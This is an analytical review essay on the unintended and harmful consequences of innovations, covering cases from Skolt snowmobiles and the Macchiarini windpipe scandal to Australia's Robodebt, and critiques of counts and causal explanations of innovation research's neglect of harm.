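Two herders in the district bought snowmobiles in the winter of 1962–63. Sixteen more people bought one in 1966–67 alone, after a stronger Swedish model came out, and by 1971 almost all seventy-two households had at least one. Snowmobiles appealed to people because a trip to the Norwegian shops and back took five hours, compared with three days by sled.

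The noise and smell of the machines frightened the reindeer, which became almost wild and ran so much that they bore fewer calves. Each machine cost about $1,000 to buy and $425 a year in petrol and repairs, and families paid for this by slaughtering reindeer and selling the meat. The average household's herd fell from fifty-two animals to twelve by 1971. About two-thirds of households gave up herding, and most of them could not find other work and came to depend on government payments.

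One family, which had bought a snowmobile fairly early, ended up with a third of all the reindeer in the community. If the average of twelve covers all seventy-two households, about 860 reindeer were left, and this family owned nearly 290 of them. The two dozen or so other households that still kept reindeer would have averaged about 25 each, half the old average. The households had been nearly equal before, but now one was rich and many had no reindeer.

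Pelto thought that the Skolts never had an opportunity to decide together whether they wanted snowmobiles. They lacked the technical knowledge to foresee what would happen. They were also used to making their own decisions, and the first buyers, who tended to be younger and richer than average, had good reasons to buy. A family that refused to buy one would still have had neighbours who drove them.

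The snowmobile's share of the decline is harder to determine, because severe winters or poor grazing could also have reduced the herds, and Rogers's account gives no figures for a similar district without snowmobiles. But Pelto relied on more than the timing. He described how the machines reduced the number of calves and why families slaughtered more animals, and another researcher could check both against records of births and meat sales.

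### Warnings in Stockholm and Canberra

Nobody seems to have warned the Yir Yoront or the Skolts. In two recent cases, people inside large institutions did raise objections.

The surgeon Paolo Macchiarini implanted artificial windpipes in three patients at the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. McKelvey and Saemundsson (2020), in *The grey zones of technological innovation*, reconstructed the case from more than a thousand pages of reports from ten public investigations and related statements. They decided against interviews, partly because people still disagreed strongly about the case.

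In 2008 the Swedish government announced a programme to make the country's research more competitive, and spent €590 million on it between 2010 and 2014. The Karolinska Institute, a medical university, won a grant for regenerative medicine, the use of stem cells to repair or replace damaged tissue. It used the grant to attract more funding, and McKelvey and Saemundsson estimate that it spent between €33 million and €50 million on the field in those years. In 2010 the institute recruited Macchiarini, who was famous for a windpipe transplant two years earlier, and put him in charge of a research centre. Under the institute's influence, the hospital employed him too.

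In 2011 Macchiarini and his colleagues implanted the first synthetic windpipe of its kind, a plastic frame seeded with stem cells. They implanted a second later that year and a third in 2012. They had neither ethical approval for research nor permission to use the stem-cell product. The hospital's managers had decided that formal approval was unnecessary because the patients were critically ill and had no alternative. All three patients later died.

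Macchiarini's team nevertheless published the first operation as research, and the institute reported the operations to the government as a great success. Other researchers argued that the implants could not be working as well as the team reported. The hospital did not renew his contract in 2013, despite pressure from the institute. In 2014 four doctors who worked for both institutions filed a formal complaint. The institute cleared Macchiarini of misconduct in 2015, even though its external examiner had been very critical. It removed him only after a television documentary in early 2016 caused a public outcry.

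McKelvey and Saemundsson partly attribute the failure to a "grey zone," where it is unclear whether an experiment's benefits outweigh its risks. Doctors have long tried unproven treatments on desperately ill patients, whereas scientists who experiment on people must get approval first. Macchiarini's team defended the operations as treatment. But under the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code of medical ethics, doctors who try an unproven treatment should then study it as research where possible. By that standard, at least the second and third operations should have been part of an approved research project.

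Several of the investigators wanted the law to allow such treatments in extreme cases, but only with outside approval, and only once unless the doctors set up a proper study. They seemed to assume that reviewers would have noticed how weak the evidence was and stopped the operations. McKelvey and Saemundsson doubt this, because reviewers would have had to rely on publications about the earlier animal experiments, and an expert group later found that these had misrepresented the results.

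Official reports are good evidence of who approved what and when, but they are much less useful for establishing what the surgeons privately expected, and therefore how far they foresaw the harm. It is also unclear how much the funding contributed to the harm. The Karolinska Institute won seven grants from the same government programme, and the study follows only one of them. A comparison with the other six might show whether the pressure for impressive results caused trouble elsewhere or whether the main mistake was to hire and protect one man.

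Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed people who had no say in it. From 2015 to 2019, the government automatically compared tax and welfare records to look for people it had overpaid. The system often spread a person's yearly income evenly over twenty-six fortnights, although entitlement to benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits in the second half. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$500 every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported earning nothing, so the system bills her for money she doesn't owe.

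Benbya and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Rinta-Kahila and others of a government scheme meant to streamline debt collection. The scheme caused severe psychological distress and ran inefficiently. Benbya and colleagues use cases like this to argue that unintended consequences are not inherently unforeseeable and often happen because nobody thinks hard enough at an early stage.

In this case, though, government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, as a royal commission later found. Their advice was about the law, so it does not prove that anyone predicted the distress. But anyone who understood the legal problem could have worked out that people would receive bills for debts they did not owe, and that this would distress them. In de Zwart's terms, the harm was unintended but at least partly anticipated. A rule that forced the government to act on the lawyers' advice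 would have been more useful than another study of the consequences.

### Ninety-five effects of open data

All four of these cases became known because something went badly wrong. De Oliveira and dos Santos Júnior studied a much less dramatic innovation, the decision by the government of Brazil's Federal District, which includes Brasília, to publish its data for anyone to reuse. They first asked nine innovation researchers to review their classification, then interviewed seven people involved in the programme for about five hours in total. They started with the official in charge, who led them to the others, including developers, users and people with only a distant connection to the programme. They used a document for the views of a regulator.

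They found 95 mentions of consequences and sorted them into the eight combinations of Rogers's three distinctions.

| Kind of consequence | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, predictable | 11 | 14 |
| Direct, unpredictable | 0 | 10 |
| Indirect, predictable | 39 | 7 |
| Indirect, unpredictable | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | **54** | **41** |

Undesirable consequences made up 43.2% of the mentions. De Oliveira and dos Santos Júnior had expected pro-innovation bias to make the share smaller, but the official who ran the programme was well aware of its difficulties. The consequence mentioned most often (five times) was that parts of the government competed for credit for transparency. Everyone who mentioned it found it unpleasant.

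About three quarters of the consequences (74.7%) were predictable. De Oliveira and dos Santos Júnior conclude that people often accept an innovation's bad effects in order to get the good ones. However, that 74.7% combines good and bad effects. Of the 54 desirable consequences, 50 were predictable, compared with only 21 of the 41 undesirable ones.

Only 21 of the 95 mentions (22.1%) fit Rogers's Generalization 11-2 by being either desirable, direct and predictable or undesirable, indirect and unpredictable. Rogers was right, at least in this case, that harms are harder to foresee than benefits. His generalization fails because most of the harms were direct (24 of 41) and most of the benefits were indirect (43 of 54). This makes sense for open data, because officials face the extra work and the quarrels straight away, while the public benefits only if somebody uses the data to hold the government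 to account. With a new variety of seed, by contrast, the farmer gets the bigger harvest first and the social effects come later.

These percentages don't support a claim about innovations in general, because they come from seven interviews about one programme in one city. The researchers started with the official in charge and found the other interviewees from there. The 95 are mentions of only 57 different consequences, so the quarrel over credit counts five times. A trivial nuisance also counts as much as a serious harm. The researchers classified effects that people already knew about, and nobody had written down their expectations beforehand, so the "predictable" effects were not necessarily predicted.

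### How far a case can take the argument

A good case study explains how harm happens. Skolt families, for example, were slaughtering reindeer to pay for petrol, which a table of herd sizes and snowmobile sales would not show. An observer on the spot can also see who gains and who loses, such as the family that ended up with a third of the reindeer. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that innovation is always good.

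Cases like these are not evidence of how common such harm is, because researchers do not choose them at random. Pelto chose the snowmobile because its effects were striking and therefore easier to trace. McKelvey and Saemundsson call the Macchiarini affair an extreme case and do not claim that it is representative, even of Sweden. Both choices were sensible for studying how harm comes about, but a collection of cases chosen this way makes innovation look more harmful than it is.

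An invented example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose that 1,000 innovations reach small communities and 20 of them end in disaster. Researchers publish case studies of 10 of the disasters, because they are interesting, and of 10 of the other 980 innovations. Half of the published cases are disasters, although only 2% of the innovations were. The bias can also go the other way. If an innovation does slow, dull damage that no visitor notices, nobody may write about it.

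The same innovation can have different consequences in different places. Steel axes also reached other peoples who used stone tools, and *The Revolution of the Ax*, a 1959 article, mentions both fortunate and unfortunate effects. Rogers relied heavily on anthropologists' descriptions but admitted that generalising from them is difficult or impossible.

Hindsight causes another problem. After the scandal broke, it was easy to see that Macchiarini's critics had been right. But colleagues criticise many new treatments, including some that later prove their worth. An investigator who studies only the failures misses the critics who were wrong. Judging whether the Karolinska Institute should have listened sooner requires knowing how often such complaints turn out to be justified.

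Sharp at least made a prediction that somebody else could check. Taylor admired him for this and remarked that few anthropologists have had enough faith in their ideas to do the same. To improve such studies further, Rogers suggested that researchers interview the same people before and after an innovation arrives, or try the innovation in a few places before it spreads. To learn how common harm is, researchers would also have to choose which innovations to follow before anyone knew how those innovations would turn out.

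## Counts of the innovation literature

Researchers have published some studies of the harm that innovations do, so the charge of neglect must be about how few there are. Several scholars have tried to settle this by counting. Most of their results suggest neglect, but the scholars counted different things in different bodies of research, and critics have misdescribed the figure they took from Rogers.

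### Rogers's 0.2%

According to Gripenberg and colleagues, Rogers noticed that only 0.2% of innovation research articles addressed consequences. The figure comes from a table in his 1983 textbook that sorts diffusion research into eight types, such as studies of opinion leaders and of how quickly an innovation spreads. According to a footnote, however, the table's percentages are shares of findings rather than articles. Rogers took them from an analysis of the 1,084 empirical publications available in 1968, which reported 6,811 findings, or "generalizations". One example is that innovators tend to have larger farms. Of these findings, 58% were about what makes some people more innovative than others. The 0.2% about consequences would be about fourteen findings.

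In a later chapter, Rogers reported that 38 of the nearly 1,500 publications available in 1968 dealt with consequences, or about 2.5%. That is still low, but it is more than twelve times the figure that critics quote.

Both numbers can be right. The average empirical publication reported about six findings, so 38 average ones would have reported nearly 240. Studies of consequences evidently reported far fewer, probably because many were case studies. Sharp's article on steel axes, for example, describes one people at length, and little of it can be restated as a general relationship between two variables. Counting findings therefore gives very little weight to the work of anthropologists, who had studied consequences the most.

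Rogers also counted good and bad consequences together. As a model for future research, he recommended a 1968 study by Mason and Halter, who used farmers' innovativeness, among other things, to explain about half of the variation in how much Oregon farms produced. This is a study of consequences, but not of harmful ones, and Rogers did not say how many of the 38 publications were like it.

Rogers did not repeat the count. By 1981 the diffusion literature had grown to 3,085 publications, and he reported only his impression, from reading them, that the proportions had not changed much. If he was right, about 78 of them were on consequences, twice as many as in 1968.

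The size of the whole literature is uncertain too. Rogers knew of 304 publications on diffusion by marketing scholars. Glazer and Montgomery searched 25 journals in economics, marketing and management and found 488 articles and books. The counts differ partly because they used different criteria for what counts as a diffusion study. Companies also kept many of their own marketing studies secret, so a count of published research would leave out any of those that showed a product was hurting people.

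### Twenty-six articles

Sveiby and colleagues at Hanken presented their own count at a conference in Vienna in June 2009. They searched EBSCO, a commercial database of journal articles, for those that had "innovation" in the title and studied undesirable consequences. They found 26, which they put at 1 per 1,000.

The ratio implies a total of about 26,000 articles. However, *Beyond the pro-innovation bias* (2010), which states the project's aims, reports "hundreds of thousands" of hits for "innovation", and far fewer when the group narrowed the search to "negative or undesirable consequences". If the total were 200,000, 26 articles would be 1 in about 7,700. The larger total presumably includes articles that only mention innovation somewhere in the text.

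Requiring "innovation" in the title excludes many studies of particular products. The search would miss Pelto's book *The Snowmobile Revolution* and Sharp's article on steel axes. It would also miss many studies of benefits, such as a trial showing that a new vaccine works. These omissions distort the ratio only if people who study harm are less likely to use the word, which they probably are. A toxicologist writing about a pesticide has no reason to call it an innovation, but an economist writing about what firms gain from new products may well use the term.

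The search is a reasonable way to find out what scholars write about when they see themselves as studying innovation. The result is also fairly robust for that purpose, since even if the search missed nine out of ten relevant articles, the true number would be 260 out of 26,000, or 1%. But the search is nearly useless for estimating how much people know about the harm done by new products.

The group's other conclusion, that the proportion "has not changed since the 1960's", is much weaker. The group compares its 1 in 1,000 with Rogers's 0.2%, or 2 in 1,000, and treats them as roughly the same. But Rogers's figure is a share of findings, covers good consequences as well as bad, and describes diffusion research, whereas the Hanken search included anything with "innovation" in the title. Rogers's count would include the Oregon farm study, but the Hanken group's would not.

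Rogers's 38 out of nearly 1,500 publications is about 25 per 1,000, so comparing publications with publications would suggest that the share has fallen by 96%. This is no more believable than the claim that the share stayed the same, because the two counts differ in subject and method. Nobody can tell from these figures whether innovation researchers have become more or less interested in harm.

The Hanken group seems to have recognised that the first search needed checking. For their 2012 book, Sveiby and colleagues ran a second search in the five most influential journals of innovation studies and read the field's six most influential handbooks. The handbooks are a better test of the claim because their editors have to decide what newcomers to the field need to know. If they leave out harm, the choice of search term can't be the reason. Slides presenting the book by Gripenberg and colleagues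 summarise the chapter as concluding that research on unintended and undesirable consequences is "almost non-existent".

According to the same slides, less than 0.5% of innovation research discusses anything other than intended positive effects. The slides do not explain where this number comes from. It is not an update of the earlier count of 26 articles, because it uses a broader category that would also include unplanned benefits.

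A search of the field's own journals has a different weakness because, as Godin pointed out, scholars who map innovation studies leave out work on social effects. But economists are well placed to study job losses, and management scholars to study employee stress, so the field's boundaries do not explain why either topic would be missing.

### What the most cited articles discuss

Counting titles shows how many articles there are on a subject, but not what the other articles contain. To find out, Segercrantz, Sveiby and Berglund read some of them closely in *A discourse analysis of innovation in academic management literature*.

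In October 2015 they searched Web of Science, a citation database, for articles in its 185 management journals with a word beginning "innovat" in the title. They found 7,050 published from 1986 to 2014. They used three citation measures to pick the 150 most influential and read the abstracts. They then chose 32 articles to read in full, starting with the top 25, dropping those written for practitioners, and selecting by hand so that the final list covered the same topics as the abstracts. In each article they looked for answers to six questions, including what drives innovation and what it leads to.

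All 32 articles discussed either how to drive innovation or how to overcome barriers to it, and gave its effects only marginal attention. The effects they mentioned were mostly benefits to the innovating firm, such as profit, growth and survival. The articles demonstrated some of these benefits and only asserted others.

The 32 articles also contained little about benefits to customers or society. This is some evidence against the theory that researchers ignore harm because they are too enthusiastic about innovation, since enthusiasts would presumably want to show that society gains. A narrow interest in the firm explains the neglect of both harms and wider benefits. Segercrantz and her colleagues find a "discourse of faith" in the goodness of innovation, but they also call the focus on the firm a discourse of self-preservation, which fits this evidence better.

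In a 2004 review, Anderson, De Dreu and Nijstad complained that researchers had almost always treated innovation as the thing to be explained and hardly ever as a cause. Rogers had made the same complaint about diffusion research in 1983. He wanted researchers to ask what happens to people after they innovate, as well as what makes them innovative.

The 32 articles are a deliberately unrepresentative sample, under half a percent of the total. An article on harm that few people cited could not have been included, so the study shows what management scholars pay attention to rather than everything they publish. Two of the three readers had also spent years arguing that the field is biased. Anyone can easily check the finding that all 32 articles are about promoting innovation, but "marginal attention" is a matter of judgement. Segercrantz and colleagues themselves say it is perhaps unsurprising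 that management research is about how to manage things.

### Reviews that start from the harm

Other scholars have collected research on the harms of innovation without measuring what share of the innovation literature it makes up. The review by Biggi and Giuliani, which has 62 citations in Scopus, may be the most cited journal article of this kind in the debate.

Biggi and Giuliani used two techniques that group publications by their references. Bibliographic coupling links two articles if they cite the same earlier works, which shows who is working on similar problems now. Co-citation analysis links two earlier works if later articles cite both, which shows which older ideas current researchers share. For example, if two articles about stress at work both cite a book on burnout and a 1989 paper on why people accept new software, coupling links the two articles, and co-citation links the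 book and the 1989 paper.

Biggi and Giuliani found five strands:

- work-related consequences of technology acceptance
- unsustainable transitions
- the downside effects of innovation and growth
- the dangers of emerging technologies
- the dark side of open innovation, in which firms develop ideas together with outsiders

The review can't test whether innovation researchers seldom study harm, because it doesn't compare the number of articles on harm with the total number of articles on innovation. Its method separates articles that draw on different earlier works, and it puts studies of stress at work and studies of dangerous new technologies in different groups. Scholars in these two areas therefore seem to share relatively little reading, so even researchers who study harm may not know much about each other's results.

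Reviewers have since looked at narrower subjects. Sabaruddin, McBryde and D'Ippolito (2022) reviewed research on the dark side of business model innovation, meaning changes to how a firm makes money. They found negative consequences for both the firm and its stakeholders.

The most recent count comes from information systems, a neighbouring field that studies how organisations use computers. Benbya and colleagues searched a set of leading journals, chosen by the field's professional association, for papers published up to November 2024. They searched titles and abstracts for nine phrases that combine "unintended", "unexpected" or "unanticipated" with "consequences", "outcomes" or "results". They report finding 72 papers. Of these, 31 did not study the unintended consequences of information technology, 28 reported some as a side finding, and 15 were mainly about them. These subtotals add to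 74, so either two papers were counted twice or one of the numbers is wrong.

About two in five of the papers that contained the search terms were about something else, so a count based on the terms alone would have been much too high. The search must also have missed relevant papers, because it did not include "dark side" or "perverse effects", which Benbya and colleagues mention as terms that researchers use for similar ideas.

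Some of the fifteen papers report surprising results. In one, labels on news stories recommended by AI made people believe true stories less but did not change their belief in fake ones. In another, employees whose company sent them fake phishing emails as a security test felt betrayed, which led some to resist the company's security rules. A third found that emotional support in online health communities helped recipients but could harm other users, who compared themselves with the recipients.

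Eleven of the fifteen papers appeared in 2021 or later, and none before 2013. Interest in the subject has probably grown, though the phrase may also have become more fashionable. Benbya and colleagues do not say how many papers the journals published in total. Most of the research they found is about undesirable effects, and they complain that it neglects unexpected benefits. People who study unintended consequences in this field therefore seem to have the opposite bias to innovation researchers in general.

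The table sets out the counts that come with figures.

| Literature | How the researchers searched | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion research to 1968, by finding | Content analysis of 1,084 empirical publications | 6,811 findings | 0.2% on consequences, good or bad |
| Diffusion research to 1968, by publication | Content analysis | Nearly 1,500 publications | 38 on consequences, good or bad |
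| Articles in EBSCO, 2009 | "Innovation" in the title, narrowed to undesirable consequences | About 26,000, implied by the ratio | 26 on undesirable consequences |
| Management journals in Web of Science, 1986–2014 | "Innovat*" in the title, then close reading of influential articles | 32 read, from 7,050 | All 32 on driving innovation or removing barriers |
| Leading information-systems journals, to November 2024 | Nine phrases in titles and abstracts | Not given | 15 mainly on unintended consequences |

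### What share would be enough

None of these scholars says what share of innovation research should be about harm, and without such a standard, 0.1% sounds shocking mainly because it is small. Most research on building bridges is not about the people who lose business when a new bridge diverts traffic, and engineers are not usually called biased for this.

The right amount of research depends on how much harm there is and how much is already known about it. One good study may be enough for an obvious and simple harm, but a hundred may be too few for one that takes decades to appear and has many possible causes. The share of articles on undesirable consequences can't be used to tell these cases apart, because the hundredth paper on a familiar problem counts as much as the first paper on an unknown one.

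A researcher could get a more useful count by taking a random sample of widely adopted innovations and checking, for each one, whether anyone in any field had looked for bad effects and whether its promoters could easily have found the results. This would take far more work than searching a database, but it would count the toxicologist's pesticide paper as research on the effects of an innovation, whatever its title.

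An easier improvement would be to compare the number of studies of harm with the number of studies of effects in general. If 5% of articles examine the effects of innovation, and nearly all of these measure only profits, the field is neglecting other effects. If half of them also look at employees or neighbours, the low overall share mostly shows that researchers in this field prefer to study causes.

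### The separation of discourses

Sveiby and colleagues concluded from their count that the discourses are separate, and that harm is studied in fields other than innovation research. According to *Beyond the pro-innovation bias*, the theories used in those fields come from perspectives such as sociology and science and technology studies. Brandão describes a similar history in a journal of science and technology studies. Scholars in several distinct communities have long criticised modern science and technology, but fields outside economics and management were slow to take up innovation as a subject, despite occasional calls to do so from the 1970s onwards.

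This may be a sensible division of labour. Regulators, for example, require evidence that a new medicine is safe before a company can sell it, whether or not innovation researchers write about side effects.

The Hanken group considers this separation dangerous. It argues that the separation leaves innovators without guidance on harm and has made innovation studies "routinized", meaning that scholars keep doing the same kind of research out of habit. In its view, a warning in a medical journal does not help the managers who need it, because they read management journals, if they read journals at all.

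The right view probably depends on the innovation. The division of labour works best where somebody has the job of collecting evidence of harm and the power to act on it, as drug regulators do. A manager who wants to reorganise an office usually doesn't need a regulator's approval. In *Negative consequences*, an encyclopedia entry on organisational innovation, Segercrantz and Sveiby (2025) give work-related stress as an example of the harm reorganisation can do when it makes people work harder. They argue that a literature biased towards innovation gives organisations little help with such problems. The gap could do real damage here, since managers would naturally look to management research for advice.

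Even so, a gap between literatures does harm only if someone would have acted on the missing knowledge. In his research on the financial crisis, Sveiby examined a standard handbook on mortgage-backed securities, which had 264 chapters over six editions. According to slides by Gripenberg and colleagues, only one industry expert criticised the products' fundamental flaws, in the fifth edition in 2001. This shows how little criticism a practitioners' literature may contain. But the warning appeared in the industry's own handbook seven years before the crash, and the people selling the products carried on despite having easy access to it.

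The Robodebt lawyers likewise gave their advice to the government that was planning the scheme. Nobody seems to have foreseen what snowmobiles would do to reindeer herding, so the Skolts did not miss any knowledge from another field. The Hanken group's argument would be much stronger with a few examples of promoters who did harm because a warning never reached them.

The separation was never complete, and it seems to be weakening. Rogers included the anthropologists' work on steel axes and snowmobiles in the leading textbook on diffusion. *Industry and Innovation*, which published the special issue on the dark side of innovation, later included Biggi and Giuliani's review in its thirtieth-anniversary collection of 30 influential articles, according to *Paper included in Industry and Innovation Anniversary Collection*, a notice from their research group, REMARC. Segercrantz and Sveiby still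 say that innovation research has neglected negative consequences, but they now also describe an emerging field of critical studies that examines them.

Citation analysis could measure how separate innovation research is from research on the effects of the same products. A researcher could count how many innovation articles about, say, pesticides or office software cite any medical or environmental research on those products. If hardly any do, the fields are separate. To find out whether the separation matters, the researcher would have to ask the people who promote these products what they had read and what they did about it.

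## What surveys, interviews and history say about the causes

Counting articles can show that innovation researchers seldom study harm, but it can't show why. Critics usually blame pro-innovation bias. Harms may also be harder to study than adoption, or researchers may study whatever their funders, employers and journals reward. Each of these two explanations is at least as plausible as bias. The evidence on causes consists of Rogers's knowledge of his own field, a survey of authors, some interviews with computer scientists and a history of the word "innovation".

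### Why diffusion researchers stopped at adoption

Rogers blamed the sponsors of diffusion research, who treated adoption as success, along with one-off surveys and the difficulty of measuring consequences.

A sponsor can narrow the research without suppressing anything. In one of Rogers's examples, a home computer manufacturer asks a researcher to study how its product is spreading and to recommend ways to speed up the spread. The researcher can do both honestly and competently without finding out whether families are better off with a computer.

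In the 1950s and 1960s, multinational companies used diffusion studies to help plan their advertising of infant formula in poor countries. Many mothers there could not afford enough powdered milk, so they diluted it, often with dirty water, and many babies died of diarrhoea. After the public became alarmed in the late 1970s, diffusion researchers began to study how to persuade parents to return to breast feeding, and some helped governments run campaigns. Rogers presented this as a sign that the field was overcoming its bias. But the researchers were still studying how to change people's behaviour, so their attitude to innovation may have changed less than the demand for their skills.

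The choice of method explains part of the neglect. A farmer can say in one interview when he first planted hybrid corn, but a researcher who wants to know how the corn changed the village has to come back later. Collecting data over time can also disturb the process being studied. When Rogers and his colleagues studied an innovation while it was still spreading, the agency promoting it used their first results to improve its campaign. Still, by 1983 Rogers could draw on several studies that had interviewed the same people more than once, so suitable methods existed. He called diffusion researchers "highly stereotypical" for relying almost entirely on surveys, which suggests that they kept to surveys as much out of habit as because other methods were difficult.

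Measurement is an obstacle to studying consequences. Rogers wrote that foreigners in India are puzzled to see cattle wandering freely while people go hungry, because they don't realise that the cattle provide manure for fuel, fertiliser and building. A foreign researcher evaluating a scheme to reduce the herds could easily overlook the lost fuel when counting the extra grain.

But most of these difficulties apply to benefits too. A drought makes it just as hard to tell whether a fertiliser raised yields as whether it damaged the soil. So difficulty can explain why researchers preferred studying adoption to studying effects, but not why those who did study effects would look mainly at good ones. One reason may be that an innovation's benefit is usually its stated purpose, so a researcher knows what to measure. A harm could be almost anything, and could happen to someone who never used the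 innovation.

Sponsors' interests don't explain all of the neglect either. Rogers complained that researchers also neglected people who gave up an innovation after trying it, yet a company would pay to know why customers stop using its product. The more likely reason, which Rogers gave elsewhere, is that failed innovations leave few traces.

### What authors said when asked

Sveiby and colleagues asked authors why there is so little research on harm, and pro-innovation bias and funders' interests ranked highest among the answers. Their summary of the results includes neither the number of respondents nor the response rate. If they asked only people who had written the 26 articles they found, and each article had two or three authors, they asked at most about eighty people.

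This is a weak test, because it asked people who already study harm why others don't. They may be right, but it would be better to ask some of the people who don't study it. A survey of published authors also misses anyone who tried to study harm and gave up because the data were too poor, so it probably understates this problem. The ranking also depended on which explanations the researchers suggested.

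Researchers who write about harm could say from experience whether funders had turned them down. A list of rejected proposals would be stronger evidence than an opinion about vested interests. Asking a random sample of innovation researchers the same questions would also show how many had ever considered studying harm, and what discouraged them.

Published articles are better evidence of what scholars take for granted. Segercrantz and colleagues read 32 influential management articles and found that some of the reasoning was circular. Their main example is a 1990 article by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal on "absorptive capacity", a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge and apply it commercially. Spending on research increases this capacity, which encourages the firm to spend more on research. A scholar could study that loop without asking how the firm's products affect people.

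Researchers in the field also tolerate some criticism. Segercrantz and colleagues cite Eric Abrahamson's 1991 article on management fads for the point that scholars rarely question the value of innovation. That article is itself one of the 32, so at least one article became one of the most cited in its field despite raising the problem.

### People who make the innovations

Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, asked people who build new technology, rather than those who study innovation, how they think about its consequences. They interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities for 30 to 45 minutes each. Half were doctoral students or postdocs and half were professors, and nine worked mainly on AI or related subjects. All did applied research that had led, or could lead, to systems for the public.

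All 20 researchers said that considering unintended consequences was important, and 18 had already seen their own research cause some. But none routinely looked for them in advance, and four said they spent no time on it. They thought about consequences when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. One junior professor said, "I still think that's important, but I just think it's really hard."

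Do and colleagues identified two main barriers to anticipating consequences. Researchers had no established method for doing it, and they were under pressure to publish quickly. One machine learning professor didn't want to stop and think about the question, saying "I want to keep going." Many participants also wanted more colleagues with different backgrounds, and some students assumed their supervisors would already have spotted any problem. None of the participants reported using the brainstorming tools that already exist for this purpose.

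Two participants discovered harm only after they published. They wanted to add a warning to their papers but could not without retracting the work or adding a lot of new material. So researchers may know about harms that never appear in the literature.

Participants also gave reasons why the problem was not theirs to solve. Several relied on their university's ethics board, although the US federal rule governing these boards bars them from considering effects on society. Others thought good intentions were enough protection. A professor whose research aimed to reduce an existing problem said that "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences", despite having once issued a public disclaimer in response to one. This belief in good intentions is the closest thing to pro-innovation bias in the interviews, but it concerns one's own work rather than innovation in general.

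Some researchers also mentioned funding. One student had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and had come to terms with this because "that is kind of why they were funding us". The surveillance was unintended only from the student's point of view. A postdoc said grant applicants usually present the impact of their research in a positive light.

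Do and colleagues link the lack of know-how to ignorance, and the rush to publish to eagerness for an immediate result, two of the causes on Merton's list.

Twenty interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, especially as the interviewers picked the participants deliberately and all of them worked at leading research universities on one continent. People also tend to tell an interviewer that an ethical question is important, so their unanimous answer is weak evidence. Their admission that they did almost nothing about it is more credible, because it was embarrassing. Their explanations deserve more caution, since people find it easier to blame the publishing system than themselves.

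The interviews are only indirect evidence about scholars who study innovation, though these scholars probably face some of the same pressures. If an innovation's consequences take ten years to appear, a junior lecturer who needs publications within three will study its adoption instead.

### A word that became a compliment

Godin looked for the origins of the bias in the history of the word "innovation". According to slides about the book by Gripenberg and colleagues, his chapter argues that innovation was forbidden for 2,500 years and that people now feel they must innovate to survive. People used to apply the word to politics and religion. In 1548, for example, the English government issued a proclamation against people who "innovate" in church ceremonies on their own authority. In the twentieth century, Godin writes, the dominant meaning narrowed to new technology. He calls the overall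 change "de-contestation", because people stopped arguing about whether innovation was good.

In 1976 George Downs and Lawrence Mohr, whom Rogers quotes, remarked that people had become disillusioned with "progress" and "growth" but still associated innovation with improvement. Godin thinks innovation scholars adopted this attitude without examining it. They start from innovation's contribution to economic growth and hardly ever ask what innovation is.

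In another chapter of the book edited by Gripenberg and colleagues, Martin Fougère and Nancy Harding compare how academics and policymakers talk about innovation. They argue that being modern has come to mean being Western, and that innovation has become part of Western identity. If they are right, some people may hear criticism of innovation as an attack on modern life. Policymakers also expect a lot from innovation. Segercrantz and colleagues note that the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, both described it as essential to recovery from the 2008 financial crash, which Sveiby says financial innovation had helped to cause.

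A history of this kind can show that approval of innovation is not inevitable, since people disapproved of it for centuries. It can also date the change, which shows whether approval came before the research it supposedly shaped. But it can't show why a particular scholar chose a subject. An economist who writes about "innovation" today may just be using the ordinary word for new products. Evidence about motives would have to come from sources such as grant applications, referees' reports and letters.

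The history is also weaker evidence of changed attitudes than it seems, because the word "innovation" changed in meaning as well as in tone. A bishop in 1600 who condemned innovation in worship could have welcomed a better plough, and a modern executive who praises innovation in telephones can dislike new forms of worship. The two might agree about both technology and worship, even though one uses the word as criticism and the other as praise.

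The word "innovation" may still influence which questions researchers ask. Economists who study job losses often write about "automation" when other economists would call the same machines innovations. Perhaps "innovation" makes scholars think of gains, or perhaps scholars already interested in losses choose a less flattering word.

### Bias, difficulty or demand

Bias, difficulty and demand can all operate at once, but each would leave a different pattern if it were the main cause.

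| What researchers do about | If the main cause is bias | If the main cause is difficulty | If the main cause is demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to customers and society | Study them eagerly | Neglect them too | Neglect them unless someone rewards the work |
| Harms that are easy to find | Overlook them | Study them | Overlook them unless someone asks |
| Harm in general, once funders offer money for it | Little more than before | Little more than before | Study it much more |

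The neglect of wider benefits in the 32 management articles counts against bias as the main cause.

The interviews are evidence that difficulty of prediction is only part of the reason researchers miss consequences. Some consequences were hard to predict. One student released a prototype language system, expecting the public to ignore it, and people sent it more than a million inputs meant to make it fail. But other problems could be found without a long study, by hearing from people outside the laboratory. Another participant learned from an ordinary user test that a content-sharing app was showing some people unsuitable material. A third read comments on Reddit that raised a problem serious enough to prompt a change of research topic.

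Demand for research on the harms of innovation has grown in recent years, and the research seems to have grown with it. *From "More Innovation" to "Better Innovation"?* (Pfotenhauer 2023) links the new interest in harm to public controversies, such as the 2018 discovery that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on 87 million Facebook users. Funders including the European Commission and the British research councils have set up programmes for responsible innovation, and some make the subject a compulsory part of a grant. Research on responsible innovation is flourishing, and a 2013 article that helped to found the subject is among the most cited ever published in *Research Policy*. Even the OECD, which Pfotenhauer describes as close to innovation studies and usually unapologetic in its pro-innovation bias, issued a recommendation on responsible innovation in neurotechnology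 in 2019.

The timing only partly fits this explanation. The 2013 article appeared five years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, so some scholars were already studying the subject before that outcry. Some may have been responding to earlier funding, since the Human Genome Project had made work on ethical, legal and social questions compulsory in the 1990s. Pfotenhauer gives no figures for spending or the number of publications, and he runs a department that benefits from the new interest. He also worries that some of the work may turn into box-ticking, as one would expect if researchers did it mainly for the money.

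Benbya and colleagues report that information-systems researchers typically examine unintended consequences only after they have surfaced in practice. The delay could reflect low demand for such research, the difficulty of doing it, or both, because a public scandal makes a harm more interesting to readers and easier to find.

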